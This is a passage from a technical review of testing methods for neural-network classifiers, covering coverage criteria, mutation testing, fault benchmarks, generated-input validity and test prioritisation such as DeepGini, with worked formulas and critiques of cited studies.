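Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, claim to refute the finding about natural inputs. They describe each digit image by four properties: which digit it shows, whether the digit has a closed loop, how much ink it has (in four levels), and which of 25 regions it falls into when an autoencoder compresses it. The four properties give each image six pairs of values, such as "shows a 7" with "falls into region 12".

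To compare two sets of images, they calculate the share of value pairs in one set that never occur in the other:

SDCC(*A*, *B*) = |pairs in *A* but not in *B*| / |pairs in *A*|

If set *A* contains 200 different pairs and 30 of them are missing from *B*, the result is 15%. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits that they had rotated by up to 90°:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images |
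|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises, and they cite this correlation against Li and colleagues. But rotation causes both changes. It makes a digit harder to read and also moves it to another region of the autoencoder, which was trained only on upright digits. When Cody and colleagues left out the region, the correlation disappeared. The last column shows how much of the test data is new compared with the training data, which testers would normally want to know, but it barely correlates with accuracy.

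A comparison within each angle is more convincing. At 45°, the network classified 49% of the images correctly if all their pairs of properties had occurred among the upright digits, but only 18% if at least one pair was new. At 90°, the figures were 21% and 9%. Images with unfamiliar combinations of properties are therefore harder for the network to classify. However, two of the four properties depend on which digit the image shows, so a tester cannot use this method to find these images until somebody has labelled them.

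The experiment does not answer the objection to neuron-based structural criteria, because Cody and colleagues did not measure the classifier's activations. They concede that the criticism "may be true" for DeepGauge and DeepCT, but consider their rebuttal valid because, they argue, looking at the data is equivalent to looking at the network's input layer. The input layer, however, contains pixels, not the digit's label or its region in a separate autoencoder. Digits lying on their side are also doubtful examples of natural inputs. The experiment does support measuring coverage on properties of the inputs, as Dola and colleagues do.

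### Grouping mispredictions by cause

Testers of ordinary software want to find as many different faults as possible, not to trigger the same one repeatedly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to apply this goal to networks by grouping mispredictions and treating each group as one fault.

They collected the images that a network got wrong in its training and test data. They used VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, to reduce each image to 512 numbers that describe its content, and added the correct class and the predicted class. They then compressed the resulting lists and ran a clustering algorithm, which looks for dense groups of similar points and discards isolated ones as noise. LeNet-5 on handwritten digits gave 85 clusters. It made 1,215 errors on the test set, which is unusually many for this task. The other five combinations of network and dataset gave between 137 and 187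 clusters.

The researchers then drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for all six combinations. For each of the resulting 30 settings, they correlated the number of clusters that a suite reached with its coverage and with two measures of how varied its images were. The better of these two was geometric diversity:

G(*S*) = det(*V* · *V*ᵀ)

Each row of *V* contains the VGG-16 features of one image in the suite *S*. The determinant is the squared volume that the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) has a diversity of 0.36. The calculation doesn't require labels or access to the network under test, but it does require more features than images, and a single duplicate image makes the result zero.

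| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

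Most of the coverage criteria did little better than chance, which alone would produce about one significant positive result in 30. But surprise coverage had a better record on test suites that included adversarial inputs.

The assessment of geometric diversity also depends on what one counts. In preliminary experiments that they did not publish in detail, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the share of mispredicted images instead of the number of clusters. Neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with that share.

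The correlations for geometric diversity were modest, however, ranging from 0.26 to 0.39 on handwritten digits. They were also surprisingly uniform. With 60 independently drawn suites and a true correlation of about 0.3, roughly a third of the results should have not been statistically significant by chance, but all of them were. The finding needs independent replication before testers rely on it.

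### Are the clusters faults?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters are an approximation, and they tested it by retraining. For each of the ten largest clusters for two CIFAR-10 networks, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data and retrained the network. On the remaining 15% of the cluster, the retrained networks were right 67% and 69% of the time on average, compared with 28% and 30% on the other clusters. The original networks had got all these images wrong.

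The images in a cluster evidently have something in common, but it may not be what caused the errors. The clusters were based partly on the correct and predicted classes, so one cluster might consist mostly of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. Retraining on more of these cats makes the network more likely to answer "cat", which would correct many of the others even if the network had misclassified them for different reasons. The 28% and 30% are also hard to interpret without comparison to a network retrained on the original data alone, because a second training run changes some answers by chance.

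The clusters and geometric diversity also use the same VGG-16 features, so a suite whose images are spread widely over these features may reach more clusters for that reason alone. Coverage does not have this advantage because it uses the tested network's own activations. To check for this effect, the researchers clustered the entire test set, including the correctly classified images. In eight settings, suites that reached more of these general clusters did not reach more of the error clusters. This is reassuring, but building the error clusters from a different network's features would have tested for the effect more directly.

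The number of faults also depends on the clustering algorithm's settings, such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most clearly separated groups. The algorithm treats an unusual image as noise if the network misclassifies it for a reason that no other image shares, although in an ordinary program a single failing input can reveal a distinct fault.

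### Planting mistakes on purpose

In mutation testing, researchers introduce the defect themselves, so they don't have to guess its cause. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, distinguish mutants made before training from those made afterwards. DeepMutation, a tool from 2018, can make both kinds. Before training, it duplicates, removes or mislabels some of the data, or adds or deletes a layer in the training program. After training, it changes the network directly, for example by altering weights or blocking a neuron's output.

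Altering a trained network is a quick way to plant faults, but developers rarely make mistakes of that kind. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) sorted the mistakes they do make into a hierarchy, then surveyed developers on whether they had encountered them. It also suggested using the taxonomy to plant more realistic faults.

DeepCrime (2021) implements 24 of 35 kinds of mutation that its developers derived from studies of real mistakes. Those studies drew on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the code-sharing site GitHub and interviews with experts. The 24 include wrong labels, missing data, an unsuitable learning rate and too few rounds of training. All of them act before training, so each mutant requires a new training run. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison in which mutation after training was about 150 times faster.

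Training also makes it harder to say when a test suite "kills", or detects, a mutant. In an ordinary program, one failed test is enough. But two runs of the same training script start from different random weights and produce networks that disagree on some images, so if one wrong answer were enough, a test suite could kill an exact copy of the original script.

A researcher therefore has to train both the original and the mutant several times and check whether their scores differ by more than chance. Suppose the original scores 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.2% in three runs. A mutant that scores 98.9%, 99.1% and 99.1% has not shown any defect, but one that scores 97.0%, 97.1% and 97.4% probably has. Ahmed and colleagues calculate a killing probability for every test input. If the original classifies an image correctly in all ten runs and the mutant misclassifies it in three of ten, the probability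 is 0.3.

They used these probabilities to compare mutants with real faults in two ways. Coupling strength measures how often inputs that expose a mutant also expose the real fault, and a second score measures the overlap in both directions. In the simplest case, each image exposes a defect either always or never. If ten images expose the mutant, 20 expose the real fault and eight expose both, the coupling strength is 8/10 and the overlap is 8/22, because 22 images expose at least one of the two. Mutants made before training scored significantly higher on both measures than those made afterwards.

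This supports DeepCrime's approach, with some reservations. Each of its mutants contains one mistake, while real faulty programs often contain several. Many of the real faults in the comparison came from Stack Overflow and GitHub, as did DeepCrime's list of mistakes, which may have made the mutants and the real faults look more alike.

### The suite that was supposed to be weak

Yuan and colleagues had considered a suite of adversarially altered images weak if the alterations left the network's answers unchanged. In 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used DeepCrime to check this kind of suite. They generated 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them, and the altered images killed 46.

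A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better than the ordinary test set at detecting planted mistakes, but they were not clearly worse. The altered images lie closer to the point where the network's answer changes, so even a slightly different mutant is more likely to get them wrong. They would still look worthless to someone who counted only new mispredictions, because they add none for the original network. Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, whereas the 2026 paper describes altering the test set and mentions no smaller sample, so the two suites may not be equivalent.

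Both suites missed more than half of the mutants. Some of the missed mutants may be harmless, since a network can reach the same accuracy with a slightly different learning rate.

Mutants also make detection easier than it is in practice, because the researcher can compare them with the original. A developer who has made a real mistake has only the faulty network. If it classifies 91% of the images correctly, the developer cannot tell from the test results alone whether the script is wrong or the task is hard.

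### How real are the real faults?

The obvious alternative to mutants is a collection of real faults, like the 231 from Java programs that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues used to study code coverage. Several such collections exist for neural networks. Jahangirova and colleagues examined five of them, with 490 faults in total, and found 305 suitable for analysis. They then compared each fault with the forum post or code change from which it came, and checked four conditions:

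- The faulty code matches the code in the source.
- The correction matches the one in the source.
- The training data match those in the source.
- The training data are realistic, for example a well-known dataset and not random numbers.

Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4%, met all four conditions. The researchers dropped the two conditions on training data for faults involving array dimensions, which gave them 90 faults to try to reproduce. They reproduced 49.

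People who ask for help on a forum seldom post their full program and data, so whoever builds a collection of faults from these posts has to reconstruct the missing parts. Two such collections, DeepLocalize and DeepFD, have 34 faults from the same sources, but their files differ because each group reconstructed the programs independently. Ahmed and colleagues drew on both collections and kept only faults that they could run and that visibly changed a network's behaviour. They too had to adapt some of the code.

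Many of the collected faults are also of little use for judging coverage. A collection devoted to mismatched array dimensions supplied 142 of the 305. Such a mismatch usually stops the program with an error message, so finding it doesn't require a well-chosen set of images.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria on several kinds of fault, including real ones, but note that there is still no comprehensive benchmark. Until one exists, they consider mutants a workable substitute. Researchers who look for the causes of faults face the same shortage. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) combined nine real faults with mutants from DeepCrime. If one criterion led to six of those nine faults and another to four, the difference would mean very little.

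## Whether the tools found anything beyond adversarial examples

DLFuzz and an adversarial attack both follow a network's gradients until a small change to an image produces a different answer. DLFuzz also tries to activate more neurons, but this may add little, since it hardly mattered which neurons the tool chose. Critics say such tools are adversarial attacks under another name. If so, the thousands of errors they found mostly confirm what researchers already knew in 2017, that image classifiers are easy to fool.

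### An attack and a coverage-guided search

A standard attack starts from an image *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for the change δ that maximises

*L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no pixel changing by more than ε

where *h* is the network, *L* is its loss and ε is a small limit. DLFuzz and DeepXplore differ from it as follows:

| | Standard attack | DLFuzz | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards an error | raises the loss for the correct label | raises the scores of rival classes and lowers the original's | lowers one network's score for the seed's class |
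| Other networks | none | none | keeps their scores for that class high |
| Coverage | none | activates ten chosen neurons | activates one inactive neuron |
| Permitted change | tiny changes to any pixels | small changes to any pixels | lighting or dark patches, often visible |
| Sign of an error | answer differs from the label | answer differs from that for the original | networks disagree |

All three push the image towards an error in essentially the same way. Classifiers usually have the loss −ln *F*(*x*)[*c*], where *F*(*x*)[*c*] is the score for the correct class. Dividing the gradient of −*F*(*x*)[*c*] by the score gives the gradient of this loss, so the two gradients point in the same direction. Without the other networks, the coverage term and the limits on how the image may change, DeepXplore would therefore move an image exactly as a simple attack does, apart from the length of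 each step.

The permitted changes matter more than the search method. An attacker can adjust each pixel separately, while DeepXplore's lighting option shifts them all equally. A tester could find the same failures without gradients by trying every brightness level. A steering network that turns the wrong way on a slightly darker road has failed under a condition that a car will meet, even though an attack-like search found the image.

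Pei and colleagues could allow visible changes to the images because they compared networks with each other instead of relying on the original label. But two networks can disagree even about a completely white square. Larger changes make the images less like adversarial examples, but also make it less certain that they still show anything.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A test input is useful only if it belongs to the network's task and still has the label that the test assumes. Like many studies of generated inputs, this section calls an input "valid" if it belongs to the task, and reports separately whether it kept its label.

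An ordinary program can check its own inputs, as when a square-root function rejects −1, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still names an animal. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, therefore used a variational autoencoder to judge whether generated tests resembled the training data. The autoencoder estimates the probability that it would reconstruct a given image, which is higher for images like those in its training data. The researchers set the cut-off that best separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing, and did the same for house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. This method misjudged under 2% of either kind of image in the digit comparison and up to about 6% in the house-number comparison.

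They applied this check to three tools, using four networks that recognise digits and four that recognise house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz each started from 500 images per dataset. DeepConcolic, which analyses a run of the network to find inputs that cover more neurons, started from one. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by this measure.

The share of images that the autoencoder judged invalid ranged from under 1% to 100%. Over 90% of the digits that DeepXplore had covered with a rectangle were invalid, but under 1% of those with several small black patches were. When DeepXplore changed the lighting, 94% of the images for LeNet-1 were invalid, compared with under 1% for two other networks. For DLFuzz, 36% to 46% of the images were invalid on three of the networks that classify digits and under 1% on the fourth. The autoencoder rejected every image from DeepConcolic.

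Invalid tests can also raise coverage. On LeNet-1, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. Across all tools, networks and four coverage criteria, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. Excluding DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare, the figure is about 60%, based on Dola and colleagues' tables. In many of these comparisons, the two groups differed in size. The LeNet-1 result is better evidence because its groups were the same size.

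The researchers then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured familiar images. The modified search found 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers as the original. However, the same autoencoder both guided the search and determined which images counted as valid, so the comparison does not show how many more of the images a person would accept.

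Dola and colleagues got very different results when they replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's digits and more than 60% of its house numbers, while the autoencoder had rejected only 9% to 20% of those house numbers. DLFuzz's developers had found no altered content in its images, so PixelCNN++ probably rejected them because of faint noise that does not stop anyone from reading a digit.

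### What people recognise

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared automatic validity checks with human judgement. They count an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task, even if it doesn't look realistic. For example, a heavily edited photograph can look strange but still obviously show a dog.

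The five test generators studied alter images in three ways. DeepXplore (adapted to work with a single network) and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models. Sinvad adds a random number to one entry in an image's latent vector, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of the generative model's early layers. DeepJanus turns a digit into curves and moves the points that define them.

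Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of a 5 for each of the two digit datasets, and all except DeepJanus produced 20 of pizza for ImageNet. Two people judged each image, out of 220 assessors in total, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of images that people considered valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label:

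| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Most images were recognisable, but many of the supposed errors were not errors. If Sinvad turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the network classifies it as a 1, the tool records a misclassification although the network is right. On house numbers, only 9% of Sinvad's valid images kept their label, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from its error count.

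This problem gets worse as networks improve. A tool has to alter an image further to make a good network change its answer, which makes it more likely to change what the image shows. Riccio and Tonella cite their own earlier finding that images generated to make a network fail were more often invalid for a high-quality network than for a poor one.

The house-number results may exaggerate the loss of labels, however. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, which is unlikely to turn half of all fives into other digits. House-number photographs are small and blurred and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the originals too, but the surveys did not include unaltered images for comparison. The assessors disagreed on about a quarter to a third of the house numbers, and discarding these probably removed many of the most doubtful images.

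Riccio and Tonella ran two automatic validators on the same images: Dola and colleagues' method and SelfOracle, which also uses an autoencoder but sets its cut-off without a second dataset. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images, and their results matched people's judgments 78% of the time. People considered most of the images valid, so by the paper's published counts, a validator that accepted everything would have matched their judgments about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. This suggests that 78% is not a good match, though Riccio and Tonella call it one.

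The assessors agreed that 19 images of handwritten digits were invalid, but both validators accepted all 19. Dola and colleagues' method rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 digits, all of which people could read. For ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including those from Sinvad that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. The autoencoder had learned so many small visual details from this varied dataset that it could reconstruct almost anything. The 42% in the 2021 study therefore measures departure from the training data and is a poor estimate of how many images are meaningless.

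### Searching among recognisable images

A tool that changes pixels stays close to its seed images, while a generator can produce new ones. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) points out that generators tend to filter out tiny pixel changes. A search confined to a generator's latent space can therefore miss small changes that fool a network, while a pixel-based tool such as DLFuzz misses unusual handwriting.

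Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to make generated images more recognisable with a technique called truncation. It moves an image's latent list *w* towards the average list *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

If an entry is 2 and its average is 0, setting ψ to 0.6 changes the entry to 1.2. The tool then mixes the image with one from a rival class until the classifier changes its answer. People accepted 11 of 25 digits without truncation and 20 with ψ at 0.6, though these were less varied. For CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17, an increase that could easily be chance with so few images.

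This search still resembles an attack because it looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes and requires the new image to stay very similar to the original. The changes are smoother and affect recognisable features, but as with LATTE, people may also be unsure about the resulting image.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for failures across a map of features that people can understand, such as how bold a digit is and how far it leans. Like DeepJanus, it represents digits as curves. It repeatedly picks an image from the map, bends its curves slightly and calculates which cell the new image belongs to. It puts the new image in that cell if the cell is empty or holds an image on which the network did better.

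The tool measures how well the network does by subtracting the highest rival score from the score of the correct class. For an image of a 5, scores of 0.6 for 5 and 0.3 for 6 give 0.3, while scores of 0.4 and 0.5 give −0.1, which means the network misclassified the image. The researchers chose the features by labelling 630 images themselves and looking for measurements that matched their judgement. They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and their best measurement of it hardly correlated with their labels.

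In one hour, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for each pair of features. Its average total ranged from 1,163 to 7,292 failures, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. These counts rest on the assumption that every altered 5 is still a 5. In each cell, DeepHyperion keeps the image that the network is least likely to classify as a 5, so it may favour images that have become another digit.

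The driving experiment avoids this problem because, as in AsFault's tests, leaving the lane is a failure in itself. Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a steering network in a simulator on plain two-lane roads in clear weather. The tool changed only the course of the road and rejected roads that crossed themselves. In ten hours, it found an average of 140 to 213 failures, depending on the features, compared with about five for DeepJanus. Its failures were spread over 10 to 53 cells of the map.

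No attacker had tampered with the camera images, so these failures are good evidence that testing can find more than adversarial examples. DeepHyperion also found them without using neuron coverage. Developers can use its maps to see what the failures have in common. Failures filled the most cells when the map showed how much the steering varied and how far the car drove from the middle of its lane, but a car that often drives near the edge will naturally leave its lane more often. The number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest bend are more useful for deciding which roads to add to the training data.

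### Tests from written requirements

Another way to test without a label is to start from a rule that the network must obey. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) give the example that the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. They based this rule on a Virginia law against following too closely. The rule covers only distances shorter than the law's usual interpretation allows, and it does not require braking, so any violation of the rule also violates the law.

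RBT4DNN first labels the training images, partly automatically, with terms such as "in the same lane". It then uses the images that fit the rule's condition to fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text. Finally, it generates new road scenes and checks whether the network accelerates. Fine-tuning was necessary because standard Flux produced scenes with oncoming cars and a shifting camera position.

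Mozumder and colleagues tested 23 requirements on four datasets and report that the generated images were realistic and varied, and that they revealed faults. Each requirement serves as the oracle, so a test needs neither a seed's label nor a second network. The test can also catch a mistake that every available network makes.

But the image has to fit the rule's condition. Suppose 950 of 1,000 generated scenes contain a car close ahead, and the network wrongly accelerates in 19 of them. If it also accelerates in the other 50 scenes, where the rule does not apply, the tester gets 69 reports, 50 of them false alarms. Mozumder and colleagues say that their images "frequently" satisfy the condition, which may not be often enough when real violations are rare. The fine-tuned generator also learns from existing training images, so it may not produce situations that the training data lack.

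### Ordinary bugs in deep-learning libraries

Neural networks run on software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which contain ordinary programming mistakes. Fuzzers can look for these mistakes by calling the libraries' functions with many different inputs. The criticism that testing tools find only adversarial examples doesn't apply here, because a developer can correct the faulty code.

Validity is also much easier to check for a library function than for a trained network, where people have to look at the image. The tester only has to run the function and see whether it rejects the input. For example, PyTorch's function for multiplying two batches of matrices requires both inputs to be three-dimensional arrays, and it stops with an error message if one has only two dimensions.

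Most randomly generated inputs still fail this check. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (Molina, Naziri and colleagues, 2026) studied 183 functions from the two libraries. Only 29% of the inputs produced by ACETest, an existing fuzzer that extracts rules about inputs from the source code, were valid. For each function, the researchers recorded which of 10,000 inputs it accepted and trained a classifier to predict acceptance, mainly from the dimensions of the arrays. Filtering ACETest's inputs with these classifiers raised the valid share to 61%.

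The filter also discards some valid inputs. For one TensorFlow function, ACETest produced 235 valid inputs in 32 seconds, while the filtered version produced 143 in 10 seconds. The filtered version produced about twice as many per second but rejected 92 valid inputs, any of which could have revealed a bug. Molina and colleagues report that the fuzzer still found more than 90% of the bugs when at least a tenth of the training examples were valid. Their method assumes that the library's own input checks are correct, so the classifier would learn the wrong rule if those checks contained a mistake.

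The fuzzers for trained networks came closest to this kind of result when *TensorFuzz* found inputs that led to undefined numbers.

### Can an unrealistic input still reveal a weakness?

Random characters crashed UNIX utilities and revealed real faults, even though the input was unrealistic. By the same reasoning, a network's failure on a strange image might reveal a weakness that also affects normal images.

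This argument is convincing for images that people can still read. If everyone sees a 5 despite a little noise, a network that classifies the image as a 3 is wrong. The error matters most if somebody might add the noise deliberately. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider pixel-changing tools more relevant to security than to ordinary use, where such noise is rare unless the camera malfunctions.

It is less clear that the same weakness affects normal images. Networks retrained on small gradient-based changes remained vulnerable to a fuzzer's alterations, and vice versa, which suggests that at least some weaknesses are specific to one kind of change. A direct test would check, across several networks, whether those that fail most on unrealistic images also fail most on newly collected natural ones.

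The argument fails for images that show nothing recognisable. DeepXplore's lighting option turned some digits almost completely white or black. A digit classifier has to choose one of ten answers, and none of them is right for a blank square. Its inability to refuse to answer may be a fault, but a change from 5 to 8 does not reveal a mistake about digits.

Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the network to reject unfamiliar inputs. Testers could then use meaningless images to test the detector and recognisable ones to test the network. But the detector would have to be much better than the two validators in Riccio and Tonella's study, which would have let through all 19 unreadable digits.

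## Choosing which inputs people should label

Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to get, because a fuzzer or a car's camera can produce thousands of images in an hour. Labelling them takes much more work. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 49,000 workers spent about nine years labelling ImageNet. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to use its own patients' scans to check a network it has bought, and labelling a single scan may require a biopsy. Testers therefore have to decide which inputs are worth labelling.

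### Finding errors or estimating accuracy

The same sample of labeled images rarely serves both a developer and a hospital. A developer who wants to improve a network needs labels for images that it gets wrong, while a hospital using the network needs to know how often it is right.

Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images, so its accuracy is 95%. A tester labels the 100 images that look most likely to be errors, and 60 of them are. This is useful to the developer, since a random sample of 100 would contain only about five errors. But anyone who took these 100 images as representative would conclude that the network is only 40% accurate.

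*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) distinguishes prioritisation, which ranks all inputs, from selection, which picks some and discards the rest. A tester can turn a ranking into a selection by labelling from the top until the budget runs out.

### Ranking by coverage, surprise or uncertainty

Testers of ordinary software often rank tests by coverage. Total ranking orders tests by how much each covers on its own, while additional ranking repeatedly picks the test that covers the most that earlier tests missed. If image A activates neurons 1 to 4, B activates 1 to 3, and C activates 5 and 6, the total ranking is A, B, C and the additional ranking is A, C, B.

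Additional ranking avoids repetition, but for neural networks it soon runs out of new coverage to add. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of 10,000 digit images together reached the maximum neuron coverage of LeNet-5 at a threshold of 0.75. *k*-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections takes more images to reach its maximum, but ranking by it took more than nine hours.

A tester can also put the most surprising inputs first, meaning those whose activations are furthest from the training data. A third option is to use the network's own uncertainty. Classifiers usually turn their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, with a function called softmax. DeepGini, Feng and colleagues' method, treats these numbers as probabilities:

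DeepGini(*x*) = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

This is the chance that two random draws from the probabilities give different classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. The table ranks three images by hand and adds two even simpler scores:

| Image | Probabilities for 3, 5 and 8 | DeepGini | 1 − highest | 1 − gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
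| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 − 0.66 = 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

All three scores rank A last for labeling. DeepGini ranks C above B, the gap score ranks B above C, and the highest probability alone ties them.

### Measuring the quality of a ranking

The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which here counts every misprediction as a fault. For *n* inputs with *k* mispredictions at positions *o*₁ to *o*ₖ in the ranking,

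APFD = 1 − (*o*₁ + … + *o*ₖ)/(*k* · *n*) + 1/(2*n*)

If a ranking of ten images has its two errors in positions 1 and 3, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. Random order gives 0.5 on average. For *k* errors among *n* images, a perfect order gives 1 − *k*/(2*n*), which is 0.9 here, so the best possible score falls as the network makes more errors. Feng and colleagues therefore rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1.

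On LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 0.984 in half a second. Surprise coverage scored 0.658, and neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.385. Top-*k* coverage scored 0.023, which is implausibly low. Under 1% of the images are enough to reach the maximum top-*k* coverage, and if the rest follow in random order, the score should be close to 0.5. The low score probably comes from how the program handled the unranked images.

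### Weiss and Tonella's replication

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with their own code. They compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings, 24 of them based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise and four on uncertainty. They trained 100 networks on each of four datasets (digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews) because randomness in training can change the results.

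Feng and colleagues had added adversarial examples to some of their test sets, which favours DeepGini. Many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class narrowly wins, so the top probabilities are nearly tied and the image looks uncertain. Weiss and Tonella instead added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images and reviews with typing errors. In each pair of APFD scores below, the first is for the ordinary test set and the second for the set with corrupted inputs:

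| Ranking | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (0.75, total) | 39%, 45% | 49%, 47% | 27%, 31% | 11 s |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87%, 65% | 50%, 47% | 56%, 56% | 152 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92%, 70% | 61%, 58% | 66%, 65% | 1,060 s |
| DeepGini | 98%, 88% | 71%, 69% | 74%, 69% | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98%, 88% | 71%, 69% | 74%, 69% | 1 s |
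| Monte Carlo dropout | 97%, 91% | not tested | 60%, 57% | 221 s |

DeepGini clearly beat coverage and surprise, but it was not significantly better than subtracting the highest probability from 1. The two methods tied on film reviews because they always produce the same order when there are only two classes. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 200 times with some neurons randomly switched off, did slightly better on corrupted digits but needed much more computation.

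The scores for CIFAR-10 look weak partly because the networks classified only about 69% of the ordinary images correctly. With that many errors, even a perfect ranking scores only about 85% without rescaling.

Neuron coverage did worse than random order on all four datasets, with and without corrupted inputs. Reversing a ranking turns an APFD of 27% into 73%, so putting the reviews that activate the fewest neurons first would have worked about as well as DeepGini. The number of active neurons therefore does help predict errors, but in these experiments inputs that activated fewer neurons tended to be the misclassified ones, the opposite of what coverage-based ranking assumes.

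Weiss and Tonella also used the rankings to choose inputs for further training, and found that any gains over random choice were small. On corrupted digit images, random choice raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and choosing with DeepGini instead raised it 0.9 percentage points more. In the published results for the ordinary test sets, no ranking beat random choice by more than 0.3 points. Distance-based surprise did about as well as uncertainty for choosing training inputs, perhaps because unfamiliar inputs are useful for training even if the network already classifies them correctly. *k*-multisection coverage with two sections did almost two points worse than random choice on the corrupted digit and clothing images.

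### Confident errors

An uncertainty ranking can only find errors the network is uncertain about. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a network may give a wrong class a clearly higher probability than the right one. The earlier example's classifier, which had never seen a crossed 7, might classify one as a 2 with a probability of 0.99. The image's DeepGini score would then be about 0.02, placing it near the bottom of the list.

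Such errors are more likely when the data differ from the training data, which is often the reason for testing. The fall from 98% to 88% on corrupted digits suggests that moderate changes in the data weaken uncertainty rankings without making them useless. Weiss and Tonella warn against trusting them blindly in other applications, since softmax probabilities typically understate the risk of an error.

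Selecting inputs by uncertainty can also pick many that are nearly the same. If a network is uncertain about one foggy frame of a video, it is probably uncertain about the next 20 as well, and a tester who labels them all learns little more than from the first. Selecting for diversity as well as uncertainty spreads the labels over different kinds of input. It can also find some errors that the network makes with high confidence, because it can select a crossed 7 for looking different from a plain one, however sure the network is. Judging by the clustering experiments of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, diversity should yield a wider range of errors, but not necessarily more of them.

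Several recent methods combine these signals. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes one that also uses the uncertainty of neighbouring inputs and another, SETS, that optimises uncertainty and diversity together. Its own method uses copies of the network saved at different stages of training and ranks inputs by how much the copies vary.

### Estimating accuracy from few labels

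The hospital could label a random sample. If the network's true accuracy is 80%, the estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 labels. Li and colleagues try to get the same precision with fewer labels. They call the task operational testing, because it measures how well a network works on data from the place where people will use it.

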